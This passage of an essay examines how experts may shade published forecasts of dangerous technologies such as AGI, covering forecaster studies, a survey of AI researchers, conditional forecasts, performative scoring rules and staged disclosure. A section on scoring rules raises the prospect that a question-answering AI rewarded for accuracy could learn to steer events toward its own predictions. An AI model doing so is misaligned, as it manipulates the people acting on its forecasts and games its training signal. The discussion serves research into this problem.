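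An expert can adjust her forecast to account for the effect of publishing it without deceiving anyone. But her audience can't tell whether she has done this or simply slanted the forecast unless she also gives the date she would expect if she didn't publish it.

### Evidence that experts shade

Economic forecasters are easy to study because they publish numbers every month that can be checked within a year or two. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) examined twenty years of American growth forecasts. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. Those whose firms gained most from publicity strayed furthest. Being right may occasionally make a forecaster famous, but only if the prediction was unusual.

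Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) worked out when such incentives should make forecasters bold or cautious. In a contest that only the best forecaster wins, people exaggerate their differences from the crowd. If forecasters want to look well informed, and the market takes their numbers at face value, they move their forecasts towards what everyone already believed. Once the market understands this, their forecasts become imprecise instead, much like the expert's two messages to the minister.

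Climate scientists seem to lean towards caution. James Hansen, who directed NASA's climate institute in New York, complained in 2007 of "scientific reticence" about rising seas. He recalled that when a lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who shared his view that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century, he could not do so on the spot, although specialists had told him in conversation and by email that they were deeply concerned. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues (2013) compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes. They blamed professional norms of restraint and called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

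None of these researchers could see a private forecast directly. The economists inferred shading from a pattern that differences in method might partly explain, and Hansen was defending his own position. An underestimate may also be an honest mistake. The best evidence of a gap between a private and a stated forecast is an admission, such as Robert Cooper's account of how DARPA used the Japanese threat in Congress. The motives in the studies are mostly reputation and publicity. The studies make it plausible that someone would shade a forecast to avoid an attention hazard, but they don't show how often anyone does.

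### What 2,778 AI researchers said anonymously

If experts adjust their stated forecasts to protect their reputations, an anonymous survey should bring their answers closer to what they believe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest such survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, promised to anonymise the results, and offered $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

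Because the survey was anonymous, respondents had no personal reward for bold or cautious answers. A respondent could still distort her answer to influence the published average, but 1,714 people answered the main question about human-level AI, and each answer had equal weight, so one person could move the combined probability for any year by at most 0.06 percentage points. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what a broad group of researchers say when they have little to gain from their answers.

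It is much weaker evidence that they had a definite private forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take until machines had a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 17 years. They asked the other half how likely this was within certain numbers of years, and those answers implied 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference, though the two questions sound almost the same. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every *task* better by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. With gaps this large, it would be impossible to detect that someone had shaded a forecast by three or five years. Even careful forecasters can give several different years in good faith, and *AI 2027* did so by giving both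 modes and medians.

The researchers described the survey's topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to take part. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI might arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the results, but most respondents had not studied the question closely. People working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among a sample of those who did not reply. The researchers found no sign that this changed the main results much, but people in industry have the best view of unreleased models and perhaps the strongest commercial reason to slant their public forecasts.

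The survey cannot measure shading, because nobody can match its anonymous answers to what the same people tell newspapers. It also provides no specific information about the few company leaders whose forecasts attract the most attention. The answers date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. A future survey could ask respondents whether they had ever changed or withheld a forecast because of its likely effect.

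### Forecasts that depend on policy

An expert who fears that her forecast will provoke a reaction, such as a government ban on the technology, can predict what will happen with and without that reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of predicting many Covid cases without social distancing and few with it. Climate scientists already do this when they predict temperatures under different emissions scenarios.

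The paper proves that this works reliably only if the conditions capture every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. That might be feasible for an epidemic and a single policy. But a forecast of AGI can affect the outcome through a ban, an investor, a rival laboratory or a student's choice of thesis, and nobody can list a scenario for each. Some Covid forecasters took the simpler precaution of predicting only a short time ahead, before any new policy could have much effect. That avoids the problem but gives up the long warnings that make a forecast of a dangerous technology useful.

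Conditional forecasts are still more useful to a government than a date alone. Sarma and colleagues recommend them for AGI because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell whether her decision would change that chance. Conditional forecasts also make shading a little harder, since a forecaster who wants a ban has to say what she expects both with and without one.

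### Paying experts for accuracy

Another remedy is to reward experts for being right. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, and it is *proper* if an expert expects to do best by reporting her true beliefs. A common proper rule gives a penalty of $(p - x)^2$, where $p$ is the probability she announced and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 60%, she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing 60%.

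The proof assumes that the expert's announcement does not affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Suppose that a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 if the expert announces 0%, and that each percentage point she adds attracts enough money to raise the true chance by half a point. If she announces a probability $p$, the true chance is $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$.

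| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast is 60%, but she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing 100%. The expected penalty equals $(p - f)^2 + f(1 - f)$, where the first term measures her inaccuracy and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. A less accurate forecast can therefore lower her penalty if it makes the outcome easier to predict. In this example, the rule rewards her for exaggerating, which also makes the dangerous technology more likely.

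Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast affects the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule will in some cases reward an inaccurate forecast over an accurate one. This holds even when only one accurate forecast exists and the forecast's influence is weak. Under fairly mild mathematical assumptions, an accurate forecast that is less than certain almost never gets the best score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. They were thinking partly of AI systems that only answer questions, which some researchers have proposed as a safe design. Such a system might learn to influence events simply because its trainers reward accuracy.

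Accuracy may not be enough, even when the scoring rule ensures it. In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts the chance of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if the prediction frightens them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate once readers had reacted. The expected squared penalty is the same for 10% as for 90%, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, even though a run would then be much less likely.

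For questions with two possible outcomes, they found a partial repair. If there is a limit to how strongly the forecast affects the event, a principal can design a scoring rule that brings the expert's best announcement as close to accurate as the principal likes. The rule has to penalize small inaccuracies heavily compared with what the expert gains by steering. One such rule gives the expert a score of $e^{20p}\,(1 + 20(x - p))$. In the example she would then announce 65%, and the true chance would be 62.5%. The drawback is that rewards become very uneven, with a correct forecast of 100% earning more than 300 times as much as a correct forecast of 60%. They also prove that no such repair exists for three or more outcomes, so it can't be used for an expert who must spread her probabilities over many possible years.

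*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* likewise finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation when there are two outcomes, in a model where someone can audit the expert.

Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can still reward dishonesty when experts give conditional forecasts. Suppose a technology almost certainly won't arrive by 2040 if the government bans it, but has a 50% chance of arriving by then without a ban. An expert who is paid for accuracy would prefer a ban, because it makes the outcome easier to predict. If she exaggerates the danger of doing nothing and the government believes her, it will impose the ban, and nobody will observe what would have happened without it.

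They offer two solutions. A government can pay the expert according to how well things turn out for it, plus a suitably scaled reward for accuracy. Or it can estimate how far her forecast was from the true probabilities and pay her based on that estimate. For a yes-or-no event, the estimate requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, but a technology arrives only once. The payment for good results could not be made until it was clear whether the technology had turned out well, which may be decades after the expert has retired.

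### Telling some people first

An expert who trusts some audiences more than others can share a forecast with only selected people. This works best when those people can use the forecast to prepare but can't exploit it. Frisch and Peierls told a government that could build the bomb they described. The biologists worried about mirror bacteria made a better choice by first telling colleagues who could find mistakes.

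Staged disclosure of this kind catches errors before the public sees them and gives defenders time to prepare. But each additional person told might leak the forecast. If an expert tells ten people and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 65%. Everyone outside the group also has to trust whoever chose its members. An investor who hears the forecast early can profit from it, and an expert who consults only her friends may hear only from people who already agree with her.

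Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers that could help someone make a biological weapon, after two published studies caused alarm. An editor can remove a method from such a paper and print the rest. A forecast is harder to edit because the conclusion itself attracts the attention. Anthropic faced this problem when it redacted parts of METR's report.

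An expert who decides to wait could at least leave a dated forecast with a trustee, who would publish it after an agreed event or on an agreed day. The physicists' 1939 plan protected credit for withheld papers in much the same way. A sealed forecast lets others check later whether she was candid, and she can't quietly revise it once she knows the outcome, but it can't help anyone prepare.

### A research question from 2020

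Specialists in AI forecasting noticed this problem some years ago. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to help set priorities for the field. Fifteen replied, and twelve of them scored a list of research questions from 1 to 5. One question asked which information hazards AI forecasts create, and how forecasters should decide what to guard and what to share. It scored 4.17 for importance, among the ten highest, and 3.99 for feasibility, well above the average of 3.35. These scores are averages of only ten and eight answers, so they show little more than that some specialists took the question seriously.

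Gruetzemacher and colleagues then drew up a research agenda. In its section on sharing forecasts, they suggest studying how the way a forecast is presented affects decision-makers, and borrowing climate science's ways of explaining probabilities. The section includes no project on information hazards, even though the panel had rated the question both important and feasible.

Most of the progress since then has been theoretical. Mathematicians and computer scientists now know a good deal about when an accurate forecast exists and which rewards would get forecasters to give it. RAND has told officials that forecasts of AGI can change what they predict, and METR and Anthropic have tried one way of publishing a conclusion without all the evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly people react to a forecast of a dangerous technology, although every calculation about whether to publish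 depends on it. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by showing investors, officials or doctoral students the same report with a randomly chosen arrival date for the technology, then checking whether those given an earlier date put more money into the technology, more effort into safety, or neither.
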